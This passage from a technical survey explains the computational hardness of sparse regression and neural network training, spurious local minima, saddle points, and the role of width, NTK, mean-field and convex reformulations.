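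Lin and colleagues measure the difficulty by a condition number K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖Xh‖² over sparse vectors h of length 1. Axiotis and Sviridenko found a fast algorithm that matches the best fit with s predictors to any desired accuracy but may use a constant times sK predictors. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the small-set expansion hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can replace K with a lower power such as K^0.99. According to this hypothesis, it is hard to tell whether a graph contains a small set of vertices with few edges leaving it or every set of that size sends almost all its edges outside.

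Their proof turns each vertex into a predictor. Each edge becomes an observation that penalises a difference between the coefficients of its two vertices, and each vertex adds an observation that pulls its coefficient above zero. A few nonzero coefficients can then fit well only if their vertices form a set with few outgoing edges. Finding a sparse solution is hard in these examples even though X has full column rank, which means that p ≤ n and least squares has a unique solution.

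Nobody has proved or refuted the small-set expansion hypothesis. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which follows from the hypothesis, but this proof does not establish the hypothesis itself.

In *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) give evidence that it is hard to improve substantially on the lasso's error guarantee for ill-conditioned designs, even when almost all rows are random draws from a correlated normal distribution. They start from binary bounded distance decoding, where given vectors are added with signs +1 or −1 and the task is to recover the signs from a slightly perturbed sum. Simple rounding solves this when the vectors are well conditioned. Gupte and colleagues show that an algorithm that improves enough on the lasso's guarantee would also decode in cases where rounding fails.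 They assume that decoding is hard for general vectors, and nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

For fully random correlated designs, the evidence is weaker. *Lasso with Latents* (2024) identifies a class of designs in which s log p observations are enough in principle, but efficient methods appear to need about s² log p. It also gives an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about s² log p observations. *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) proves lower bounds of this kind that also apply to dense estimators.

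Both papers base their bounds on the behaviour of low-degree polynomials of the data. Under the low-degree conjecture, if such polynomials cannot detect a hidden structure, no efficient algorithm can. Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari disproved one formal version of the conjecture in 2025, so these bounds rule out a broad class of methods but not every fast algorithm. Researchers still use low-degree bounds, and *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) combines one with a reduction from another problem believed to be hard.

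*Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that predicts well for almost any X when the set of relevant predictors is random. The number of observations it needs grows as s⁴ log p and barely depends on the condition number. The algorithm first changes variables so that, outside a small known set, the new coefficients have a small sum of absolute values. A problem is therefore hard only if its relevant predictors match the weaknesses of X. They do in the paired design above, where two predictors chosen at random would belong to the same pair with probability 1 in 9,999.

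## How hard is network training in the worst case?

Finding the best weights for a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard, even with only two predictors. Unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every dataset, but many datasets may still be easy. Gradient descent can also need an astronomical number of steps to learn some targets that a small network can represent, and bad local minima need not be the cause.

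### The training problem

Complexity theorists usually work with yes-or-no questions. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, state the problem for two-layer networks with one output as follows:

- Given: n observations with p predictors, a number m of hidden units, and a target error γ.
- Question: do any weights give a total training error of at most γ?

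There is no penalty on the weights, and each hidden unit has a constant term. Anyone who could compute the global minimum could answer the question by comparing it with γ, so training is at least as hard as answering. The difficulty depends on which quantities stay fixed as the dataset grows:

| Predictors p | Hidden units m | Target error γ | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | Zero | Polynomial time |
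| Unlimited | 1 | Above zero | NP-hard |
| Unlimited | Fixed at 2 or more | Zero | NP-hard |
| Fixed at 2 or more | Unlimited, but below n | Zero | NP-hard |
| Fixed | Fixed | Any | Polynomial time |

A perfect fit with one hidden unit is easy to find. If the unit's second-layer weight is 1, every observation with a positive outcome requires wᵀx + b = y, and every one with outcome zero requires wᵀx + b ≤ 0, where b here is the unit's constant term. A computer can check these linear constraints quickly. Once some error is allowed, the algorithm must also choose the observations for which the unit outputs zero, and there can be exponentially many choices.

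Each hidden unit divides the observations into those where it is active and those where it outputs zero. Once we fix this division for every unit, along with the signs of the second-layer weights, the prediction is linear in the remaining weights and the problem is convex. When p and m are both fixed, an algorithm by Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee (2018) finds the global minimum by trying every choice of divisions and signs. The difficulty is that there are about 2ᵐnᵖᵐ convex problems to solve. With n = 100 and p = 2, a line can divide the observations in about 10,000 ways, and the second-layer weight has two possible signs, so one hidden unit leads to about 20,000 problems. Ten hidden units lead to about 10⁴³.

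In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) extend this method to deeper networks in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They describe the complexity of training general deep networks of fixed size as wide open.

Nonconvexity alone does not make training hard. A fully connected network without ReLUs still has a nonconvex objective, but Brand and colleagues point out that training it reduces to a form of linear regression with an explicit solution. Training a linear network with missing connections, however, can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities has a solution.

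### Hardness with two predictors

Arora and colleagues asked whether training time could be polynomial in n and m when p is fixed. Froese and Hertrich proved that it cannot, unless P = NP, even for p = 2 and γ = 0. Their proof turns an NP-complete logic puzzle into a dataset. Each clause of the puzzle lists three variables, and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that each clause contains exactly one true variable.

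1. Four hidden units can form what Froese and Hertrich call a levee. With z = x₂ − slope·x₁, the function max(0, z + 2) − max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) + max(0, z − 2) equals 1 in a band along a line and falls to 0 on both sides.
2. A group of 33 or 35 observations, with outcomes 0 and 1, forces a choice. Four units can fit the group only with a levee that has one of two or three permitted slopes.
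3. Each variable gets a group with two slopes, for true and false. Each clause gets a group with three slopes, one for each variable that could be the true one.
4. Further observations make the choices agree. For each variable in each clause, there is an observation with outcome 1 where two possible levees cross. One is the clause's levee for choosing that variable, and the other is the variable's levee for "false". If the network contained both levees, the prediction would be 2, and if it contained neither, it would be 0. A perfect fit therefore needs exactly one of them, so a clause chooses a variable only if that variable is true.

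The network has four hidden units per group and no spare ones, so it can fit the data perfectly only if the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with three clauses and five variables becomes a dataset with 279 observations and a network with 32 hidden units. Trying every division of the observations would mean solving about 10¹⁶⁶ convex problems.

The theorem also rules out some kinds of approximation. When a perfect fit exists, the minimum error is zero, so an algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the minimum would have to find a perfect fit. In practice a small error is usually good enough, but the theorem does not show that it is hard to come within a fixed amount of the minimum. Froese and Hertrich expect their method to extend to this case but do not prove it.

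### Wider and regularised networks

The hardness result requires fewer hidden units than observations. When m = n, a perfect fit always exists as long as observations with identical predictors have identical outcomes, and it is easy to construct. We choose a direction along which all the distinct observations have different values, and sort them by that value. The first hidden unit switches on just before the first observation, and each later unit switches on at the observation before its own. We can then set the second-layer weights in order, each fitting its own observation's outcome without changing the earlier fits.

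Brand and colleagues show that enlarging a deeper network can also help. They copy each hidden unit until every copy feeds only one other unit. The larger network can represent every function the original could, and for a fixed size their algorithm trains it to the global minimum in polynomial time. The solution may need the extra units, so this does not solve the original problem.

Zeger and Pilanci (2026) note in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* that the theorem for fixed p covers only training without a penalty, and that convex programs can train regularised networks in polynomial time when p is fixed. Froese and Hertrich add that this approach may need as many hidden units as observations. The width is essential because a penalty alone does not make a narrow network easy to train. If λ is close enough to zero, one can still tell from the minimum of the penalised objective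 whether a perfect fit exists.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how slow training must be. To get specific running times, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false in October 2026. ETH was the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations.

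OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation on October 26. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm takes about 2^(v·log log v/√(log v)) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent and polynomial factors. The multiplier of v tends to zero as v grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cv) for every c > 0. A separate refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input. Both have computer-checked proofs.

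The lower bounds for training relied on ETH through a chain of reductions. A sufficiently fast training algorithm would give a fast algorithm for finding cliques (groups of vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other), which would in turn solve 3-SAT in fewer steps than ETH allowed. Now that such an algorithm for 3-SAT exists, there is no contradiction. The following bounds lose their support:

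- Froese and colleagues (2022) showed under ETH that training one hidden unit takes time at least n to a power proportional to p, even if the running time may also include any factor that depends only on p.
- Froese and Hertrich proved the same bound for a perfect fit with four or more hidden units.
- They also proved it for units that output only 0 or 1, with one unit when some error is allowed and with two units for a perfect fit.
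- Brand and colleagues describe their algorithm as essentially optimal for a single unit, which relies on the 2022 bound.

Goel and colleagues also proved conditional running-time bounds for training, and whether these survive depends on what they assumed.

The affected bounds may still hold even if ETH is false. The proof for one hidden unit still shows that an algorithm much faster than nᵖ would also give a much faster way to find cliques. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes that nobody knows an algorithm for finding large cliques that is significantly faster than trying every group. We could therefore derive the bound for one hidden unit by assuming directly that finding cliques is hard.

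The NP-hardness results do not depend on ETH, and P versus NP was still open in December 2026. Froese and Hertrich also proved that training four hidden units is W[1]-hard in p. An algorithm that did this in time f(p) times a fixed power of the input size, for any function f, would therefore give an equally good algorithm for finding cliques. Most researchers believe that no such clique algorithm exists. ETH would have implied this belief, which must now be assumed separately, but refuting ETH does not disprove it.

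None of this makes training faster. The new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but, according to Computational Complexity, gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem. It does not help with 3-SAT in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

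### Parity and gradient descent

The parity function shows how gradient descent can fail even when the target is simple. Take p predictors that are each 0 or 1, and choose some subset of them. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of predictors in the subset equal 1, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network needs only one hidden unit per predictor in the subset. If z is the sum of those predictors, the parity is

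max(0, z) − 2·max(0, z − 1) + 2·max(0, z − 2) − …

which alternates between 0 and 1 as z increases. The learner does not know the subset, and there are 2ᵖ possibilities.

Theorists model gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm. Such an algorithm can access the data only by querying averages of bounded functions of the predictors and the outcome, and it receives each average to within some tolerance τ. Gradient descent on the full dataset fits this description because each entry of the gradient is an average over observations. Kearns proved that no statistical query algorithm can learn the class of parity functions in polynomial time.

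A short calculation shows why gradients reveal so little about the target here. Suppose the outcome y is coded as +1 or −1, and let g(x) be the derivative of the network's prediction with respect to one weight, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With squared error, the target affects the gradient only through the average of y·g(x). Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated over uniformly random inputs. The squares of these averages, summed over all 2ᵖ possible parity targets, therefore cannot exceed the average of g², which is at most 1. So the average can exceed τ in size for no more than 1/τ² targets out of 2ᵖ.

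Suppose p = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁴, which is about the sampling error with 100 million observations. One gradient entry can then differ detectably from its value under random outcomes for at most 10⁸ of the roughly 10³⁰ possible targets. A network with 100 hidden units has about 10,000 weights, so each step covers at most 10¹² targets, and covering them all would take about 10¹⁸ steps.

Other algorithms can learn parity easily from noise-free data. Parity is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so a computer can find the subset by solving linear equations from slightly more than p observations. Kearns's theorem is about the class as a whole, so it does not mean that every target is hard for gradient descent. It applies directly to full-batch gradients, but Abbe and colleagues extended such results to small random batches, with limits on the batch size and the precision of the gradients.

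### Slow training without bad minima

The calculation for parity does not show where gradient descent gets stuck. Spurious local minima are one possibility, but an objective without any can still be very slow to minimise. Consider an extension of the two-weight example from the introduction:

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_q)²

Unless the fit is perfect, the gradient is zero only when at least two weights are zero. Small changes to those weights can increase the product, so these points are saddles and every local minimum is global. If every weight starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent brings two weights to 0.9 in about 30 steps. With ten weights, it takes about 125 million steps, because the slope at the start is only about 10⁻⁹.

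In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can have hard targets without harmful local minima. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node takes vectors from its children, combines them and passes a vector to its parent. The combination is linear in each input vector separately, as xy is linear in x and in y, but the function as a whole can be nonlinear. If every node has only one input, the tree is a chain of matrices, and the product of weights above is the simplest case.

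Tree tensor networks can represent parity. If we encode 0 as the vector (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), a node with eight weights can compute the parity of two bits, and a tree of p − 1 such nodes can compute the parity of all p inputs. For p = 16, the tree has 120 weights. Because these networks can represent every parity function, Kearns's theorem also applies to them, so gradient descent cannot learn the class in polynomially many steps.

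Furman and colleagues then consider the average squared error over all possible inputs, for any target that the network can represent exactly. Their main theorem is about minimum-norm points, which have the smallest sum of squared weights among all points that give the same function. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) is a minimum-norm point but (2, ½) is not. They prove that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum with zero error. From any point with positive error, minimum-norm or not, there is a continuous path to a lower error along which the error never increases.

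The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem, because training that starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitesimally small steps stays at such points. In the two-weight example, a² and w² always change at the same rate, so weights that start equal in size stay equal in size. Furman and colleagues show that the other assumptions also matter, since spurious local minima can appear if the target is not exactly representable, the loss is not squared error, or the network contains cycles.

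Saddle points remain. Furman and colleagues prove that wherever the gradient is zero but the error is not minimal, some connection in the tree uses fewer dimensions than it has available. For parity on all p inputs, with p a power of two and at least 4, they examine the point where every weight is ½. The network then outputs (½, ½) for every input, which amounts to guessing that odd and even are equally likely. They show that this is a saddle of order at least p/2, meaning that within a small distance δ the error can fall by at most

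C·δ^(p/2 + 1)

for some constant C that does not depend on δ.

The saddle is this flat because parity depends on all the inputs at once. The error falls only if the network's output becomes correlated with the parity of all p bits. Each of the p/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree takes two inputs, but when its weights are all ½, its output does not depend on them. If one of these nodes stays unchanged, the network's output does not depend on that node's inputs and has no correlation with parity. The top node must change too, because otherwise it gives odd and even the same score. The correlation is therefore a product of at least p/2 + 1 small changes. With p = 32 and δ = 0.1, the error can fall by at most C·10⁻¹⁷, whereas at an ordinary saddle it can fall in proportion to δ² = 10⁻².

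General guarantees that gradient methods escape saddle points in polynomial time cover only strict saddles, where the objective curves downwards in some direction. The origin in the two-weight example is a strict saddle, but the parity saddle is not. Furman and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent comes close to this saddle during training, or that such saddles are the reason parity is hard to learn. They conjecture that a similar mechanism may affect other hard targets. ReLU networks can also have spurious local minima, where training can get stuck as well.

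## Why does extra width make the global minimum easier to reach?

Extra hidden units let gradient descent escape points that would be local minima in a smaller network. In small test problems, one extra unit can raise the share of runs that reach the global minimum from 13% to more than half. Most proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum require far greater widths, and some require infinite width.

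### Spurious minima in small networks

Researchers often study this question with a teacher and a student. The teacher is a fixed two-layer ReLU network that produces the outcomes, and the student is a network of the same kind that learns to match it. In the simplest version every second-layer weight is 1, so the outcome is

max(0, v₁ᵀx) + … + max(0, vₖᵀx)

where v₁ to vₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The student has m units with weight vectors w₁ to wₘ. The predictors are independent standard normal variables, and there is no noise. The objective is half the squared difference between the two networks, averaged over all possible inputs, so it behaves like a training objective with unlimited data. Its global minimum is zero whenever m is at least k.

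In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of student and teacher sizes up to 20 units. When the two networks had the same size, 0.3% of runs ended at a spurious local minimum with six units, 35% with ten and 94% with twenty. With one spare student unit, the rate was 0.1% for ten teacher units and 49% for nineteen. With two or more spare units, they found no spurious minima.

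They also proved that these end points lie next to true local minima. Gradient descent stops when the gradient is tiny, not exactly zero, so a computer also checked, with guaranteed precision, that the objective curves upwards in every direction, that the curvature changes only slowly nearby, and that the objective is well above zero. Together these facts imply that the objective is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the end point than at the end point, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a spurious local minimum. Irrelevant extra predictors don't remove these minima. When p is large, they exist for nearly all teachers of these sizes with random weights, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular.

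The spurious minima fit fairly well. Each teacher unit contributes about 0.34 to the variance of the outcome. The spurious minimum with six units has an objective of 0.025, which leaves 2.5% of the variance unexplained, and the average spurious minimum with twenty units leaves about 1%. The best linear formula would leave 27%.

### How a unit gets stuck

In the six-unit minimum, five of the student units each lie close to a different teacher unit. The sixth is anti-aligned, meaning that it points away from the remaining teacher vector, v₁, with a component of −0.60 along it. The other five lean towards v₁, each with a component of 0.308.

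To see why this arrangement is stable, write max(0, z) as ½z + ½|z|. Because the inputs are symmetric around zero, the objective splits into two parts:

⅛‖Σwᵢ − Σvⱼ‖² + ⅛E(Σ|wᵢᵀx| − Σ|vⱼᵀx|)²

where E is the average over inputs. Reversing the direction of a unit has no effect on the second part, because |−z| = |z|. An anti-aligned unit can therefore fit the second part reasonably well, while the other units make up for its wrong sign in the first. Here the components along v₁ add up to −0.60 + 5 × 0.308 = 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1. If the sixth unit reversed direction on its own, the total would be 2.14 and the objective would rise about twelvefold, to 0.31.

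Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that these minima form families, sorted by the number of anti-aligned units. They replaced the weights with overlaps, which are the products wᵢᵀwⱼ between student units and wᵢᵀvⱼ between student and teacher units. Overlaps are enough because the inputs are normal. If θ is the angle between w and v, then

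E[max(0, wᵀx)·max(0, vᵀx)] = ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π)

and the objective is a sum of terms of this kind. With 17 units in each network, 442 overlaps describe the state of training, however many predictors there are. For very small steps, gradient descent becomes a system of differential equations in the overlaps.

Huang and colleagues solved these equations numerically from 10,000 random starting points. The final errors clustered at a few separate values. To explain the clusters, they assumed that units within each group, aligned or anti-aligned, have the same pattern of overlaps. For networks of equal size, this reduces the conditions for a stationary point to 11 equations, whose solutions closely match the observed errors. The table shows where the runs ended for a teacher with 17 units.

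| Anti-aligned units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Most of the missing runs probably ended with five or more anti-aligned units or had not settled. The exact success rates with spare units are uncertain, because other tables in the same paper give 57.5% and 64.2% for 18 student units, and 77.5% for 19. Safran and Shamir's results for the same sizes imply about 77% and 100%. All these figures show a large gain from the first spare unit.

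As the networks grow, though, one spare unit is less likely to be enough. With one spare unit, 97% of runs reached the global minimum when the teacher had ten units, but only 44% did when it had nineteen. Without the spare unit, the rates were 66% and 7%.

The type of unit matters too. Huang and colleagues also found anti-aligned units in networks of "leaky" ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, but not in a few runs with S-shaped units. When they forced the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and equally long, the aligned units could no longer lean to compensate, and the families disappeared. But with 17 units in each network, the student then failed to learn the teacher at all.

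### Splitting a unit

A spare unit lets the student split one of its units in two. Replacing a unit w by two units with weights w/2 leaves every prediction unchanged, so each minimum of the smaller network corresponds to points with the same error in the larger one. The two halves can now move apart, to w/2 + u and w/2 − u for some small vector u. Their combined output is

max(0, wᵀx) + max(0, |uᵀx| − ½|wᵀx|)

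The second term is a small positive bump along the boundary where the original unit switches on. If the student's predictions there are too low on average, with more weight given to inputs with large |uᵀx|, the bump reduces the error by an amount proportional to ‖u‖². The gradient at the split point is still zero, but the error now decreases in some direction, so the former minimum has become a saddle point.

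Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that splitting a unit creates a downhill direction at any spurious minimum of the teacher–student problem, provided the lengths of the weight vectors satisfy a condition, which they checked numerically. In the six-unit example, the curvature formula gives such a direction whichever unit we split. Huang and colleagues tested the idea by adding an inactive unit at a spurious minimum, slightly disturbing all the weights and resuming training. The network moved away from the minimum, but returned to it when no unit was added.

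The theorem covers only minima inherited from the smaller network, and a wider network can have new ones. Huang and colleagues could find no stable minimum with exactly one anti-aligned unit once the student had a spare unit. The remaining minima have two or more anti-aligned units and involve the spare unit in a more complicated arrangement. They don't arise from splitting, so looking only at the inherited minima would miss them.

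Extra width can make the objective less convex near a global minimum. When student and teacher have the same size, the global minima are isolated points, one for each way of matching student units to teacher units, and the objective is strongly convex close to each of them. With a spare unit, the global minima form continuous sets, because two student units can share one teacher unit in any proportion. Safran and colleagues prove that the objective is then not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum at which all the student's weight vectors are nonzero. Splitting a teacher unit between two student units helps to explain this. At a perfect fit, moving the two halves apart has no second-order effect on the error, but at a nearby point where the predictions are slightly too low, it reduces the error, so the curvature there is negative.

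### The neural tangent kernel

One theory of very wide networks treats training as linear regression. Suppose the m units start with random weights of typical size 1, and the network multiplies their combined output by 1/√m. To change a prediction by 1, each weight then has to move by only about 1/√m, which is 0.1% of its size when m is a million. The outputs of the hidden units barely change, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights:

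f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)ᵀ(change in weights)

where f₀ is the initial network and g(x) is the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights. The entries of g(x) are fixed features, so squared error is convex in the weights of this approximate model.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the product g(x)ᵀg(x′) for two inputs x and x′. Its values for all pairs of observations form an n-by-n table K, which plays the same role as XXᵀ in ridge regression. With step size η, each step of gradient descent on ½‖y − f‖² multiplies the vector of residuals by I − ηK. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is μ > 0 and η is small enough, each step multiplies the length of this vector by at most 1 − ημ. With ημ = 0.01, the length at least halves every 69 steps, and the training error approaches zero.

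These proofs require the network to stay close to its starting point throughout training. They typically assume very small steps and a width that grows as a high power of the number of observations, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026). They therefore apply to networks with many more units than the training data require, not to a student with only one more unit than its target requires. Safran and colleagues also note that a fixed kernel cannot learn even a single ReLU unit unless the width is exponential in the number of predictors. So this theory can't explain why one or two extra units make such a difference.

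### The mean-field limit

In the mean-field theory, the network divides the combined output of its units by m instead of √m, so its prediction is an average over units. A typical unit now has to change substantially to affect a prediction, which means that the features change during training. As m grows, the list of units becomes a probability distribution over weights (a, w), and the prediction becomes

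f(x) = average of a·max(0, wᵀx) over the distribution

Zeger and Pilanci point out that this formula is linear in the distribution, so any convex loss is convex in it too.

The earlier example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows the difference between averaging weights and averaging distributions. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit perfectly, but their average does not. A network with half its units at each of these points, however, predicts exactly 1.

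Convexity in the distribution doesn't by itself guarantee that gradient descent succeeds, because gradient descent can only move units gradually and can't make one vanish from one place and reappear in another. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that the limit of training is still a global minimum if the initial distribution covers every direction and training converges. The earlier network could not fit y = |x| because both of its units were inactive for negative x. A distribution that covers both directions always starts with some units that are active there.

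The result assumes infinitely many units and infinitely small steps. It also gives no bound on the training time, which can be enormous for targets such as parity. Huang and colleagues observe that the theory gives little guidance on how wide a finite network must be. Akiyama (2025) notes in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* that most results of this kind cover only two or three layers.

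### Guarantees at finite width

Results for finite networks either describe the landscape of the objective or guarantee what an algorithm does on it. Haeffele and Vidal's work, which Zeger and Pilanci review, describes the landscape. For two-layer networks with weight decay, a local minimum is global if at least one unit has all its weights at zero. Such a unit can start to grow in any direction. If no direction lowers the objective, no collection of new units could lower it either, because the problem is convex in the network's predictions. Haeffele and Vidal also show that a network with at least n units always has a path to a global minimum along which the objective never rises. Finding that path can be NP-hard, so its existence does not imply that gradient descent will follow it.

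Wang proves one result of each kind. Both results cover networks with smooth units, including transformers (the architecture behind current language models), but not ReLU networks. One hidden layer must have more units than n times the number of outputs. For 60,000 images and ten outputs, that means more than 600,000 units, still far fewer than NTK proofs usually need.

Let L be the squared error divided by 2n, and let J be the table of derivatives of every prediction on the training data with respect to every weight. If μ is now the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, then

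‖gradient of L‖² ≥ (2μ/n)·L

Wherever μ is positive, the gradient can be zero only if the error is zero. Wang proves that μ is positive for almost all weights and almost all datasets, so any stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum.

This does not exclude spurious local minima, because such a minimum can be a single point, which has measure zero. For example, suppose a model with one weight θ predicts θ³ − 3θ for a single observation whose outcome is −5. The derivative of the prediction is zero only at θ = 1 and θ = −1, so μ is positive everywhere else. But θ = 1 is a spurious local minimum with a prediction of −2, and gradient descent with small steps converges to it from θ = 2. The perfect fit is near θ = −2.28.

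Wang proves that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches a point where the length of the gradient is below a chosen threshold ε. The error there is at most nε²/(2μ). This bound is useful only if μ has not become too small, but the theorem gives no positive lower bound on μ. In the example, μ tends to zero as θ approaches 1.

Akiyama proves that block coordinate descent, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent, converges to a global minimum for networks of any depth. The algorithm treats each hidden layer's outputs as additional unknowns, and its objective penalizes any mismatch between them and what the layer actually computes. It works backwards from the last layer, alternately adjusting a layer's weights and the hidden outputs that feed into it. At the first layer, it must find weights that turn the observed predictors into the required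 outputs.

This last step is possible because Akiyama assumes that X has rank n, which requires p ≥ n. The slope of each unit's activation function must also stay above some positive number, as it does for leaky ReLUs. Ordinary ReLU networks need a modified algorithm and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Then the algorithm brings the objective below any chosen positive value. Akiyama's experiments used only 30 units per hidden layer, with n = 500 and p = 600, and the training loss fell steadily, as the theorem predicts. The guarantee thus depends more on having many predictors than on having many units. But when X has rank n, least squares, which is a convex problem, can also fit the training data perfectly.

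### Many spurious minima, few failures

The teacher–student results average the error over all possible inputs, but training uses a finite sample. A common strategy is to prove that the averaged objective has no spurious minima and then show that the same holds for large samples. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, show that the second step can fail when the objective has kinks.

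Their problem is phase retrieval, in which the outcomes are yᵢ = (xᵢᵀb)² and the task is to find b up to its sign. The objective is nonconvex:

(1/n) Σ |(xᵢᵀu)² − yᵢ|

where u is the candidate for b. Suppose the predictors are standard normal and b has length 1. Averaged over all inputs, the objective has minima only at b and −b. Its other stationary points are a local maximum at zero and a sphere of saddle points of radius 0.44, perpendicular to b.

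With a finite sample, spurious minima can appear close to those saddle points. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed p of at least 4, the probability of at least one spurious minimum stays above 13.6% as the sample size n tends to infinity. Their expected number grows at least as fast as n^(p/2 − 1). These minima are sharp, meaning that the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from them.

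A one-dimensional example from the paper shows how more data can fail to remove local minima. Consider −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n standard normal variables. The average of this function over all samples is −t², which has a maximum at zero. But however large n is, c is positive in half of all samples, and then c|t| outweighs t² close to zero and creates a sharp local minimum at zero. The basin extends only to |t| = c/2 and is c²/4 deep, so it shrinks as n grows. With n = 10,000, c is typically about 0.01, which makes the basin 0.01 wide and 0.000025 deep.

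Wang and colleagues searched for sharp spurious minima in small simulated problems with p = 4 and between 12 and 64 observations, and found at least one in more than half of the problems. They then ran a simple descent method with p = 100, adding a little random noise at every step. Many runs started very close to the saddle points, where the theorem places the spurious minima. The success rate rose sharply when n reached about four times p, and with enough data the method usually recovered b.

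The two experiments used different values of p, and nobody checked whether the larger problems contained spurious minima. The theorem doesn't settle whether they did, because it keeps p fixed while n grows. Wang and colleagues leave open why the method succeeds so often. The one-dimensional example suggests that the basins may be too small to trap a method that takes noisy steps. Smoothing the kinks also helps. Earlier researchers had proved that a suitably smoothed version of the sample objective has no spurious minima given enough data.

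## Can a neural network be trained as a convex problem?

Training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex problem, provided the network has enough hidden units. The convex problem is related to the lasso, and its solution gives the best weights for the network. But the problem's size grows exponentially with the rank of X, so the exact version is too large to solve for most high-dimensional data.

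### The lasso as a small network

The connection already appears with a single coefficient. Take one observation with outcome 3 and predictor 1, write the coefficient as a product uv, and apply weight decay with λ = 1:

½(uv − 3)² + ½(u² + v²)

This is a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU. Because (|u| − |v|)² is never negative, ½(u² + v²) is at least |uv|, with equality when |u| = |v|. For a given product b = uv, the lowest possible objective is therefore ½(b − 3)² + |b|, which is the lasso objective for λ = 1. Soft thresholding gives the minimizer b = 2, where the objective is 2.5. The network reaches this minimum at u = v = √2 and at u = v = −√2.

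The objective is not convex in u and v, since it rises to 4.5 at zero, halfway between the two minima. Zero is a saddle point because the objective falls at first along u = v = t, where it equals 4.5 − 2t² + ½t⁴, and rises along u = −v = t, where it equals 4.5 + 4t² + ½t⁴. If the outcome were between 0 and 1, zero would be the global minimum, just as the lasso sets small coefficients to zero.

A diagonal linear network writes every coefficient this way, as bⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. With weight decay, the global minimum of its training objective gives the lasso solution, and there are no spurious local minima. To see this, let gⱼ = xⱼᵀ(y − Xb). Where the gradient is zero, λuⱼ = gⱼvⱼ and λvⱼ = gⱼuⱼ. If uⱼ and vⱼ are not zero, these equations imply that gⱼ = λ·sign(bⱼ). If both are zero, a small change to them lowers the objective whenever |gⱼ| > λ, so a local minimum requires |gⱼ| ≤ λ. These are the lasso's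 KKT conditions, so every local minimum is global.

### Diagonal networks without weight decay

When p > n and there is no penalty, the starting weights determine which of the many perfect fits gradient descent finds. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 result by Woodworth and colleagues for two-layer networks of this kind. Training from extremely small weights ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, as the lasso does when its penalty vanishes. Training from extremely large weights ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as ridge does when λ → 0.

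*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes how training proceeds from small initial weights. The network stays close to one saddle point for a long time, then moves quickly to the next. The coefficients start at zero and become active one after another, in a sequence that resembles LARS.

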